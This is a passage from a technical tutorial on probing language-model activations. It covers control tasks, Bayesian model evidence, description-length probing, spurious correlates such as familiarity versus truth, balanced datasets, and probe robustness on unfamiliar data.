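Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used two controls. In one, they gave all activations at the same position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but randomized which questions recovered. They measured selectivity in AUROC instead of accuracy.

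| Average over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC with one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against that control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC with labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against that control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The shuffled control is more informative here because it shows how much position helps predict the real success rates. Its scores of 0.552 and 0.532 indicate that position helps very little. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model. The weakest combination was Qwen on a task about causal judgements, where the AUROC on the real labels was only 0.524 and selectivity was 0.042 against the shuffled control and −0.021 against the other control.

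Mehrafarin and Konstas chose each penalty to suit the real labels and reused it for the controls. The controls might have done better with a different penalty, so the comparison may favour the real probes. If some questions are easy and most of their activations recover the answer, a probe could also learn to recognise easy questions. Shuffling labels between questions removes that shortcut from the control, so using it would raise the real probe's selectivity. Mehrafarin and Konstas could test for this by comparing activations from the same question that do and don't recover the answer.

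### Both baselines on a truth probe

Suppose the researcher splits her statements about 200 cities at random, and her truth probe scores 95%. A probe trained on a random label for each city scores 98%, so selectivity is −3 points. On an untrained network, a probe trained on the real labels scores 80%, because 80% of the statements about each city share a label. The control task shows that her truth probe could have memorised an answer for every city. Memorised answers would score roughly 80% on the real task, as the untrained network shows, so the other 15 points seem to depend on something the trained network learned.

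If she then holds out whole cities, the probe trained on random labels should score about 50%. If the probe on the untrained network also falls to 50% while the truth probe still scores 93%, memorised city answers can't be the main explanation. The wording probably doesn't reveal the labels either, since a probe on an untrained network could usually have picked up such a clue.

Neither result counts against the possibility that the probe reads familiarity, meaning how often the names in a statement occur together. A network learns this from its training text, so an untrained copy has no such signal, and random city labels are unrelated to it. A probe that reads familiarity would therefore beat both baselines as easily as one that reads truth. So would a probe that adds up separate learned signals for geography and arithmetic. A probe could also beat them by reading a signal that the trained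 network's later layers ignore, because neither baseline involves altering the network's activations as it runs.

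## Does comparing whole models help where a single best probe does not?

Comparing whole models helps to catch a probe that could have fitted any labels, but it can't distinguish truth from a correlate that predicts the labels better. The researcher calculates how probable her labels were before training, averaged over every probe that the prior allows, rather than how well the best probe fits them. This average is the model evidence, or marginal likelihood. A very flexible probe tends to have low evidence because it divides its probability among all the labellings it could have fitted.

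### Averaging over every probe

With b fixed at zero for simplicity, the evidence for a model M is

p(Y | X, M) = ∫ p(Y | X, w) p(w | M) dw

The model M includes the network and layer that supply the activations, the type of probe, and the prior over the probe's weights. The evidence dropped out of the MAP derivation as a constant, but it differs between models, so the researcher can use it to compare them.

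*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an example from David MacKay, who popularised the method in machine learning. Someone sees what looks like one block behind a tree. Two blocks of equal height standing side by side could look the same, but they could also have produced many other views, so this view is more probable if there is only one block.

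The same reasoning applies to memorising. Suppose 1,000 activations are all perpendicular to one another, each has length 64, and coin tosses decide their labels. Under the default prior (τ = 1), each logit is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the others are. All 2^1,000 labellings therefore have the same evidence, 2^(−1,000), or −693 nats on a log scale, which is no better than guessing. The MAP probe still memorises the labels, as in the earlier coin-toss example, and cuts the total penalised loss from 693 nats to 6.7, a large improvement that the evidence does not show.

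A similar guarantee holds for any activations. A model's evidence adds up to 1 over all possible labellings, so most labellings can't have high evidence. If the labels are coin tosses, the chance that the model's log evidence exceeds that of guessing by at least k nats is at most e^(−k). For 10 nats, that is about 1 in 22,000. This bound holds for any number of probe weights, provided the researcher chose the model before seeing the labels.

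### The cost that the MAP objective leaves out

The Laplace approximation estimates the evidence by replacing the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate, which gives

log p(Y | X, M) ≈ −Σ ℓᵢ − ‖w‖²/(2τ²) − ½ Σ ln(1 + τ²hⱼ)

The first two terms are the MAP objective with its sign reversed. They measure how well the best probe fits and how large its weights are. In the third term, hⱼ is the curvature of the total loss along the jth of a set of perpendicular directions in weight space.

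The third term measures how much the labels narrowed the range of plausible weights. If the prior's standard deviation along some direction is 1 and the posterior's is 0.1, the log evidence falls by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. Directions that the training activations don't cover have hⱼ = 0 and don't lower the evidence, even if there are thousands of them. But if a probe has to set a thousand weights precisely, each of those weights lowers it.

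The approximation can be far off. For the 1,000 coin tosses, it gives a log evidence of about −1,010, but the exact value is −693. The true posterior is lopsided because the labels rule out logits with the wrong sign but barely limit how large those with the right sign can be. Lotfi and colleagues add that the approximation depends only on the posterior's height and curvature at one point, and that large models need even cruder versions of it.

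### Choosing λ from the training data

In MacKay's framework, the researcher picks the prior variance τ² that maximises the evidence, so she doesn't need a validation set. Setting the derivative of the Laplace formula to zero, with the hⱼ held fixed, gives

τ² = ‖w‖²/γ, where γ = Σ τ²hⱼ/(1 + τ²hⱼ)

γ is roughly the number of directions in which the labels, and not the prior, determine the weights. If the current probe has ‖w‖² = 0.4 and γ = 40, the new prior variance is 0.01. With 2,000 statements, that means λ = 1/(2,000 × 0.01) = 0.05. She refits the probe with this λ, recalculates γ, and repeats until the values settle.

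She is again using the labels to choose her prior, which weakens the guarantee about coin tosses. If she tries 100 values of λ, the chance that at least one beats guessing by k nats is at most 100e^(−k), so she can correct for the search by subtracting ln 100, or 4.6 nats. She has no such simple correction if she tunes a separate prior variance for each of 4,096 weights. Lotfi and colleagues showed that a flexible enough prior can overfit. They used a small neural network as the prior mean of a regression model and trained it to maximise the evidence. The trained model fitted the training data but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere.

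The evidence can also penalize a wide prior too strongly. Suppose only large weights read the concept well, while smaller ones fit the labels moderately well. A prior wide enough to include the large weights also includes many that fit badly, which lowers its average fit. With little data, the narrower prior can have higher evidence even though it leads to a worse probe. Lotfi and colleagues note that this bias disappears as data accumulate.

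### Scoring a representation together with its probe

Immer and colleagues used evidence to compare whole pairs, each consisting of a representation (the activations or word vectors from one source) and a type of probe. For each representation, they searched over linear probes and neural probes with one or two hidden layers, tuning the weight decay by MacKay's method. They scored the representation by the evidence of its best probe, so BERT could be scored with a nonlinear probe and another representation with a linear one.

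They applied this to 28 tasks, most of them about grammar, such as predicting a word's case or tense in one of six languages. Four were about whole sentences or passages. For the grammar tasks, they compared multilingual BERT and fastText with two baselines. One gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, which carries no information. The other gave each distinct word its own fixed random vector, which encodes only the word's identity.

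Random vectors never had higher evidence than a pretrained representation. That is reassuring, but random vectors are an easier baseline to beat than an untrained network, whose activations still carry information about the input. On two of the sentence-level tasks, the pretrained representations scored only slightly higher than random vectors, so their best probes may have mostly predicted the more common label.

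FastText had higher evidence than BERT for tense, and for every word-level task in Turkish. Immer and colleagues suggest that fastText does well in Turkish because it builds word vectors from pieces of words, and Turkish words contain many meaningful pieces. BERT was better in every language at labelling grammatical relations between words. These models date from between 2017 and 2020 and are tiny by current standards, so the rankings are weak evidence about today's language models. The finding that a representation's rank can depend on which probe the researcher allows is more likely to still apply.

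On the word-level and relation tasks, a nonlinear probe usually had the highest evidence for every representation except the random vectors. But evidence measures how well the network and probe explain the labels together, not how much each contributes, so higher evidence doesn't make a nonlinear probe better for finding out what the network has computed. In Othello-GPT, for instance, the nonlinear probe computed the disc colours itself.

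Linear probes could still be too flexible. When Immer and colleagues weakened the penalty on linear probes that read German parts of speech from BERT, the gap between training and test loss widened and the evidence fell. In an experiment on English, they tuned the penalty separately for each weight, and the best linear probe for every representation had a group of weights that the penalty pushed almost to zero.

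### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

The evidence is also a product of predictions:

p(Y | X, M) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to the next label after learning from the earlier ones. (The formula omits the activations for brevity.) A model with high evidence therefore learns to predict the labels from few examples. The negative base-2 logarithm of the evidence is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

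Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turned this into a practical test. They imagine that Alice has the activations and labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue through 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and so on, up to the full dataset. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total length of this online code is

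L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | its activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

The online code only approximates the evidence, because Alice and Bob use one trained probe at each stage instead of averaging over the posterior. But they never have to send the probe's weights or calculate the Laplace approximation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm and has no explicit complexity penalty. A probe with too much capacity does badly only because it predicts badly early on.

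Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The lengths in the table are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags | Online code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
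| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to send. The random tags took more bits with all ten probe designs, whereas accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by code length was also the same for all five random seeds, while the ranking by accuracy changed with the seed.

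They also used a variational code, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution and explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the weights. Its length is an upper bound on the negative log evidence. It gave similar results, and its training method also removed unneeded units. For layer 1, the probe's second hidden layer kept 35 units for the real tags and 260 for the random ones.

Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a copy that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights above them. The online code was shorter for the trained network on all seven tasks. The variational code was also shorter, except at layer 2 for coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There it was slightly longer for the trained network (56.8 against 54.3 thousand bits).

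### Can a short code still come from memorised answers?

Sending the random tags at layer 1 took 515,000 bits, about a tenth of what it would have taken without compression, because the probe can learn each word's tag once and predict it from then on.

The same would happen if the researcher gave each of her 200 cities a random label. Her 2,000 labels would contain only 200 bits of information. No code can send them in fewer than 200 bits on average, but a good one could come close. So the labels would look highly compressible even though the network encodes nothing about them.

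Code length can still reveal a difference that accuracy misses. With so few cities, selectivity can be close to zero even if a strong truth feature cleanly separates all her statements. But the real labels might then take only a few dozen bits to send, because the probe has to learn only one direction.

This comparison fails if the truth feature is noisy. If the probe is wrong about 5% of statements and is equally confident about all of them, sending the real labels takes about 570 bits, which is more than sending the random city labels takes. The researcher should therefore still hold out whole cities.

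Lotfi and colleagues also point out that the earliest predictions count as much as the latest ones. A model that predicts the first labels badly but learns quickly may end up better than a model with higher evidence. They propose dropping the first terms of the product, which gives the conditional marginal likelihood. This is a better guide to how an alarm will perform after training. The full product is suited to measuring how easily a probe can learn the concept from the activations.

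Description-length probing is still in use. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which tests ways of explaining how models use the text they are given, includes such a probe.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The posterior can also improve a probe's predictions. *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (Wang, Ku and colleagues, 2023) uses a distribution over linear classifiers to distinguish two reasons for an uncertain answer: the labels near an activation may conflict, or the training data may contain no similar activations. An ordinary probe could give a probability of 0.5 in both cases.

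Their method rescales every activation so that the prior logit has the same standard deviation for all of them. With the settings they used, this is about 2.2, compared with 64 for the default logistic probe on standardised activations. The posterior has a closed form, so they don't need to search for a MAP estimate.

The Gaussian process probe was tested only on image models. On pictures of coloured shapes, it was about as accurate as an ordinary linear probe and needed as few as ten examples for some concepts. Its clearest advantage appeared when half of the positive labels were randomly changed to negative. An ensemble of 100 linear probes, each trained on a different resampling of the data, gave probabilities near 0 or 1 after eight or more examples, while the Gaussian process probe's predictions centred on 0.5, the correct value.

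It also recognised unfamiliar inputs about as well as the best specialised methods, but those inputs were images of random noise. "Paris is not in Japan" is a harder case. If its activation resembles those of the false training statements because the names form an unfamiliar pair, the probe can label it false with high confidence, even though it is true.

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, use a Bayesian probe to revise the argument that probes should be as powerful as possible, which both of them had helped to make a year earlier. Their Bayesian mutual information depends on how much labelled data d the probe has seen:

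I(R → T | d) = H(T | d) − H(T | R, d)

T is the label and R is the activation. The first H is the expected loss on new examples for a predictor that uses only the label frequencies, and the second is the expected loss for a probe that also uses the activation. If the model assumptions are correct, the difference approaches the ordinary mutual information as the amount of data grows. With limited data, it measures how much information a learner can extract, so a network's activations can be more informative than the raw text. The difference can also be negative if access to the activations makes the predictions worse.

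Pimentel and Cotterell found negative information for BERT and two similar models when they had little data for labelling grammatical relations in English. FastText's vectors helped even then. They blame overfitting under a weak prior, and theirs was very weak, with a standard deviation of 10 for each weight. But they used the MAP estimate instead of averaging over the full posterior. Averaging would probably have made the probe less confident, so some of the negative information may come from this shortcut rather than from the activations.

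A more recent comparison suggests that the benefit doesn't always come from the Bayesian treatment. *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) fits Bayesian linear models to a language model's activations to predict whether its answers are correct. Simpler non-Bayesian versions also did significantly better than a baseline that used the language model's own output probabilities.

### The prior and the correlate

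Evidence depends on the prior much more directly than accuracy does. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that a family of models doesn't define a code until someone combines its members into a single probability distribution. For a probe, the prior combines them, so the scale of the coordinates matters.

The earlier coordinates A and B both separate true from false statements perfectly, A at ±10 and B at ±0.1. With τ = 1 and 2,000 statements, a probe that reads only A has a log evidence of about −1.6 nats, and one that reads only B has about −452. After both coordinates are standardised, each probe has about −24. Tuning τ separately for each coordinate would also remove the difference. But a probe that reads a whole activation usually has a single τ, which can't correct for a concept that is weak compared with everything else in the activation.

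Even a well-chosen prior doesn't stop the evidence from favouring a signal that only correlates with the concept. Suppose the network has a truth signal that matches the researcher's labels for only 95% of her 2,000 statements, because the network is mistaken about some of the facts. It also has a signal for familiar pairings of names, which matches 99% of the labels. Both signals are ±1. With τ = 1, a probe that reads only truth has a log evidence of about −404 nats, and one that reads only familiarity has about −124. The evidence favours familiarity by 280 nats, and doubling the number of similar statements would roughly double the gap.

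Familiarity really does explain these labels better, so the result is not an artifact of approximation. Immer and colleagues say that their method makes no assumption about which features are spurious. That is sensible for comparing representations, but it means that model evidence can't identify the concept the researcher had in mind. To reverse the result, she has to change the data. She could add statements like "Paris is not in Japan", for which familiarity always gives the wrong answer and the truth signal is still right 95% of the time. The two probes tie after about 85 such statements.

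## Why would a probe use a correlate when the concept is available?

A probe will use a correlate whenever doing so lowers its training loss or its penalty, even if the concept alone predicts every label. So even when the activations contain a clean truth signal, a truth probe may not rely on that signal alone. Regularisation doesn't fix this and can make it worse. The researcher's best protection is to include training statements in which the correlate is present without the concept, or the reverse.

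### When the correlate adds accuracy

In the simplest case, the concept signal is noisy and a correlate helps the probe predict the labels. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. A second coordinate tracks familiar pairings of names. In the training data, it also averages +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with independent noise of the same size. A probe that uses only the truth coordinate classifies 84% of statements correctly. Adding the two coordinates raises that to 92%, because their errors partly cancel.

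Any sensible training method will therefore use both truth and familiarity. If the correlation between them then reverses, as it does for "Paris is not in Japan", the two signals cancel on average and accuracy drops to 50%, while a probe that used only truth would still get 84%.

### A wider margin with no gain in accuracy

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved a stronger result for a setting that favours the probe as much as possible. Their lemma concerns the maximum-margin direction, which a logistic probe approaches on separable data as its penalty vanishes. It makes these assumptions:

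- The activation is disentangled, so some coordinates hold only the concept and the others hold only the correlate.
- The concept coordinates separate the labels perfectly.
- The correlate coordinates separate the labels of the margin points, which are the examples closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept.
- The data are centred, so the boundary passes through the origin.

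Under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe always puts some weight on the correlate.

The proof starts from the best concept-only probe, with its weight vector w scaled so that the margin points have a logit of exactly 1 in favour of the correct label. It then tilts w by an angle θ towards the correlate without changing its length. The logit of a margin point becomes

cos θ + ‖w‖β sin θ ≈ 1 − θ²/2 + ‖w‖βθ

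where β is how far the correlate places that point on the correct side. For a small tilt, the loss of θ²/2 is much smaller than the gain of ‖w‖βθ, so every margin point moves further from the boundary. The other examples had logits above 1 to begin with, and a small enough tilt keeps them there. The tilted probe therefore has a wider margin than the best concept-only probe.

The correlate only has to be right about the margin points, which can be a small minority. Suppose the truth signal is ±3 for 1,900 statements and ±1 for 100 statements about obscure places. A correlate of size 0.5 agrees with the label for the 100 obscure statements and disagrees for the other 1,900. It is wrong 95% of the time, yet the maximum-margin direction leans 27 degrees towards it, which widens the margin from 1 to 1.12. With scikit-learn's default penalty, the tilt is still about 19 degrees. (A very strong penalty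 reverses the sign of the correlate's weight, because the difference in means counts all the statements equally.)

The lemma requires the correlate to be right about every margin point. This is why the maximum-margin direction ignored the correlate in the earlier two-coordinate example, where the exceptions were as close to the concept's boundary as the ordinary statements. Kumar and colleagues show that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient when the concept occupies a single coordinate. Moving some of a probe's weight to the correlate without lengthening the weight vector leaves less for the concept, so the correlate has to make up the difference at every margin point.

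The lemma also doesn't give the size of the correlate's weight, which could be negligible. It applies only in the limit as the penalty approaches zero, but researchers fit probes with a nonzero penalty.

### What the Gaussian prior adds

A finite penalty also favors probes that use correlates. Suppose truth and three correlates each move their own coordinate by ±1 and agree on every training statement. To reach a logit of 4, a probe that reads only truth needs a weight of 4, so its squared length is 16. A probe with equal weights on all four coordinates needs a weight of only 1 on each, so its squared length is 4. Under a prior with τ = 1, the second weight vector's log density is 6 nats higher, which makes its density about 400 times as high.

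The correlates don't need to agree with the label perfectly. Take the best probe that gives a correlate no weight, and add a tiny weight ε to it. The total loss falls by about

ε Σ yᵢeᵢcᵢ

where cᵢ is the correlate's value for statement i and eᵢ is again the probability of the wrong label. For small enough ε the L2 penalty is negligible by comparison, so the change is an improvement. (If the sum is negative, a negative ε does the same.) A probe with an L2 penalty therefore uses every correlate for which this sum isn't exactly zero.

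The sum is also useful for designing datasets, because the statements the probe predicts poorly, those with large eᵢ, count the most in it. An L1 penalty would keep a correlate with a small sum at zero weight if the correlate lies along a single coordinate.

### Detecting a concept that isn't there

Kumar and colleagues also tested what a probe does when the correlate is present but the concept is not. They generated 1,000 "sentences", each made of ten random number words or ten random other words, and trained a small network to tell the two kinds apart. The concept was sentence length, which they could change by adding the word "pad" ten times. They trained the network only on sentences of the same length, so the task did not require it to encode length.

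They then trained probes to predict length on datasets in which length matched the network's own task label for a fraction κ of the sentences. At κ = 0.5, where the two are unrelated, the probes were about 50% accurate. Accuracy rose with κ, although the activations were the same kind as before. A probe that reads only whether a sentence contains number words would score κ, or 80% when κ is 0.8. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with the language model RoBERTa when they probed for negation words in a network trained to detect contradictions.

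In another test, the activations did contain the concept, and the probe was about 94.5% accurate when the concept and the correlate were uncorrelated. As κ rose, its accuracy again rose, but so did its reliance on the correlate. Choosing the most accurate probe would therefore have meant choosing one of those that relied most on the correlate.

Their measure of this reliance is easy to apply to a truth probe if the researcher has labels for the correlate. She trains a second probe on statements that all have the same value of the correlate, then compares the two probes' accuracy on exceptions, where the correlate and the label disagree. If the second probe gets 90% of the exceptions right and the original gets 60%, the spuriousness score is |1 − 60/90| = 0.33.

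### Using a shortcut and memorising the exceptions

Kumar and colleagues' lemma shows that a probe will use the correlate a little. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a probe can use the correlate more than the concept. They studied shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a correlation that breaks down in new data. In their simplest experiment, each input had 300 coordinates. One was the concept, which always equalled the label of ±1. Another was a correlate ten times as large, which agreed with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 were random noise.

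A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples with the ordinary logistic loss and no penalty classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on test data in which the correlate agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It scored about 90% on the test examples where the correlate agreed with the label and about 30% on the rest.

The classifier had used the correlate for most of its training examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise. This combines the earlier example with a strong correlate and the one in which each statement had a private direction. A probe that uses only the concept needs a weight of 1, and so a squared length of 1, to give every example a logit of at least 1. With 2,000 statements, 20 exceptions and 4,096 coordinates, a probe that uses the correlate and the noise can reach the same logits with a squared length below 0.1. The maximum-margin solution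 is the shortest vector that reaches those logits, so it favours the correlate and the noise over the concept.

Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability if the exceptions are few, the noise has enough dimensions and the correlate is large enough. Their theorem covers cases with fewer coordinates than examples, where many researchers would not expect a linear classifier to overfit.

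An L2 penalty helped little. In a version with 800 coordinates, a tiny penalty raised accuracy on the reversed test data to about 50%, which is chance. Stronger penalties gave worse results than no penalty, because an L2 penalty favors the large correlate, which needs less weight to have the same effect on the probe's output.

### Would equal margins help?

Puli and colleagues propose favouring equal margins instead of wide ones. In their setting, a classifier must be using only the concept if every training example has exactly the same logit in favour of its label and there are fewer coordinates than examples. Using the correlate would shift the logits of ordinary examples and exceptions in opposite directions, and the noise could not cancel the difference.

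They tested four loss functions that discourage logits from growing beyond a certain size. The simplest, spectral decoupling, adds a penalty on the squared logit to the usual loss. For a linear probe, this is essentially the same as whitening the activations and applying the ordinary L2 penalty, so a researcher can try it without new software.

They also trained whole networks on three standard datasets. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and correlate, averaged over two runs. They used labels for the correlate to choose the training settings in the "tuned with" columns but not in the "tuned without" columns.

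| Dataset and correlate | Ordinary loss, tuned with | Spectral decoupling, tuned with | Ordinary loss, tuned without | Spectral decoupling, tuned without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type; background | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Hair colour; gender | 72.8% | 81.4% | 57.5% | 70.3% |
| Toxic comments; mentions of identity groups | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

These are substantial gains, but the guarantee holds only if the concept signal has a constant size. In the earlier example with 100 obscure statements, the truth signal is ±1 for some statements and ±3 for others. Giving them all logits of the same size requires twice as much weight on the correlate as on truth, which tilts the probe 63 degrees away from the truth direction. Spectral decoupling would produce this tilt, which is much worse than the 19 degrees under the default penalty. The guarantee also fails when there are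 more coordinates than examples, because a probe can then equalise the logits by memorising the examples. Both problems are likely with real activations.

### Networks hold information they don't need

Correlates would be less of a problem if networks encoded only what their task required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether they do, using networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set of networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, which made tense useless for the task. They trained another set on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets for tense.

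With one common architecture, the probe scored 82.8% on the network whose task didn't require tense and 82.9% on the comparison network, where chance was 50%. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and the object. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to around 63%, but the two kinds of network still hardly differed.

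The probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so it wasn't linear. The automatic labels for tense also agreed with the original labels only 89% of the time, so some of the training pairs probably weren't in the past tense. An artificial task avoided this labeling problem. The network compared the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of them. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, although the task didn't require it. Smaller networks retained less of this information.

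Training a network on one value of a concept, as Kumar and colleagues did, doesn't ensure that the concept is absent. Their evidence that it was absent is the 50% accuracy at κ = 0.5, and anyone who repeats the test needs the same check.

A probe can use many correlates of a concept. A language model's activations may encode a statement's length, topic and tense, and the rarity of its names, whether or not the model uses them. If one of these correlates with truth in the probe's training data, the probe can put weight on it.

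### An accurate probe can be aimed at the wrong thing

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, deliberately built probes that rely on spurious correlations. They worked with concept activation vectors, which are directions that a linear probe finds for a human concept, often in an image classifier. These probes were nearly as accurate as standard ones, so a researcher couldn't tell the two kinds apart by accuracy. This result alone doesn't prove that the standard probes also relied on spurious correlations.

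Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that probes are more likely to capture spurious correlations than to represent only the intended concept. They recommend also measuring whether a probe responds to the right part of an image and whether it still works when the image is altered. Statements have no equally obvious "right part", so a truth probe would need different tests.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

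A correlate can also be the absence of another concept. Suppose a network stores "legal", "French" and "angry" in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. All the training texts are French, half are also legal, and the other half are also angry, with every concept at the same strength. A probe for "legal" then points along the "legal" direction minus the "angry" direction, whatever the regularization penalty. It scores 100% on new texts of these two kinds. But a text that is equally legal and angry, and not French, falls exactly on the probe's decision boundary, and if it is slightly more angry than legal, the probe classifies it as not legal.

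Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, used this kind of split, training on some pairs of concepts and testing on a pair that had never occurred together in training. They argue that when a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe that is perfect on the training combinations will fail on new ones.

Better data would fix the probe in the example if all the concepts had equal strength, because a different straight line separates all three kinds of text. If the strengths vary freely, no straight line works, because the texts that are legal to some degree fill two thirds of the plane and a straight line can't separate them from the remaining third.

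How often this happens in real networks depends on how many concepts are active at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million concepts with 100 active at a time. A nonlinear method needs roughly 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs roughly 20,000. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but not for the linear one.

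They propose working out which combination of concepts best explains each activation, instead of applying a fixed probe. That requires knowing the concepts' directions, and the methods they tested learned these poorly when there were many concepts. On Pythia-70M, a real but very small language model, their approach beat probes on the raw activations. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the advantage they report is over sparse autoencoders, another method for finding concept directions, so linear probes may still be hard to beat in practice.

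### Datasets that separate the concept from the correlate

The researcher can prevent her probe from using familiarity by including every combination of familiarity and truth. A balanced set could use these four kinds of statement in equal numbers:

| Statement | True? | Familiar pairing? | Negated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Yes |
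| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |

Neither familiarity nor negation now predicts truth on its own. A statement is true if it has a familiar pairing or a negation but not both, and a linear probe can't compute that rule from these two features, as with the Othello discs. High accuracy would mean that the network had already combined them. The probe could still be reading something else that the network computes from both, such as how likely people are to write the sentence.

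A probe can still use a correlate that agrees with the label for exactly half of the statements. Suppose there are 2,000 statements, and the 1,000 where the correlate agrees with the label include all 100 with a weak truth signal. The overall correlation is zero, but the probe with the default penalty still leans 21 degrees towards the correlate, because its errors are largest on the weak statements. The researcher should therefore check that the correlate is balanced among the weak statements too.

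If she already has an unbalanced dataset, she can discard ordinary statements until the groups are equal. With only 20 exceptions in 2,000 statements, this leaves about 40 statements and a greater risk of overfitting. She could instead give the exceptions more weight in the loss. This helps under a moderate penalty, but Puli and colleagues point out that it doesn't change the maximum-margin solution, which depends on the examples' positions and not their weights.

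A researcher can also hold the correlate constant, as Kumar and colleagues did for their comparison probes. If every training statement has a familiar pairing, the probe can't learn to use familiarity. But she then has to use negation to make the false statements, so negation becomes the new correlate. She also won't know whether the probe works for unfamiliar pairings until she tests it on some.

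Minimal pairs are statements that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" have the same city and wording, so neither the city nor the wording can predict the label. Training the probe on the difference between the two activations in each pair cancels whatever contributes equally to both. Anything that always changes along with truth remains, and in this pair that includes how familiar the statement is. A balanced set of minimal pairs, with negated versions of each, would remove that correlate too.

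For some concepts, nobody knows how to write a pair of sentences that differ only in that concept. It is easy to change the country in a sentence, but much harder to change whether its author sounds sincere without changing anything else. Kumar and colleagues note that even when such pairs exist, how useful they are depends on how diverse they are and whether they cover every aspect of the concept.

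The number of combinations also doubles with each yes-or-no property the researcher balances. Two properties require four kinds of statement, but ten require 1,024, which leaves about two of each kind in a dataset of 2,000. In practice, the researcher has to choose a few correlates to balance and leave the rest to chance.

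## How well do probes hold up on data unlike their training set?

Most probes do worse on data unlike their training set, but the size of the drop varies widely. Some truth probes trained only on sums also work on statements about cities. However, a linear probe that detects most short requests for help with cyberattacks misses 99% of those placed inside very long prompts.

Testing a probe on held-out statements from its training source can't show whether it relies on a feature that correlates with the label throughout that source. An out-of-distribution test uses a different source, such as chemistry statements for a probe trained on statements about cities, so memorised answers and correlates specific to the city data no longer help.

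A probe can transfer to new data without reading the concept, because a correlate of the concept can be present in both datasets. A truth probe can also get many answers wrong on new data while still reading truth, because all its scores have moved to one side of the threshold.

### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, measures only how well a probe ranks examples. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which plots the share of true statements the probe accepts against the share of false ones it accepts as the threshold moves. Ties count half:

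AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. An AUROC near 0 means the probe separates the classes almost perfectly but swaps them.

Suppose the truth probe's logits follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones. Its AUROC is 0.998, and a threshold of zero gives 98% accuracy. Now suppose every logit is 3 higher on a new topic. The AUROC is still 0.998, but the probe labels 84% of the false statements as true, and its accuracy falls to 58%. The researcher could fix this by changing the bias b, without changing the probe's direction.

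A probe must also be calibrated, so that, for example, 90% of the statements it gives a probability of 0.9 are true. Doubling every logit doesn't change the AUROC or the accuracy at a logit threshold of zero, but it turns that 0.9 into 0.99.

When a probe is used as an alarm, its error rates at the chosen threshold matter most. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe flags 90% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests. More than 99% of its alarms would be false, even though its AUROC would be about 0.995 if the scores for attacks and for ordinary requests followed bell curves of equal width.

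### Truth probes and the word "not"

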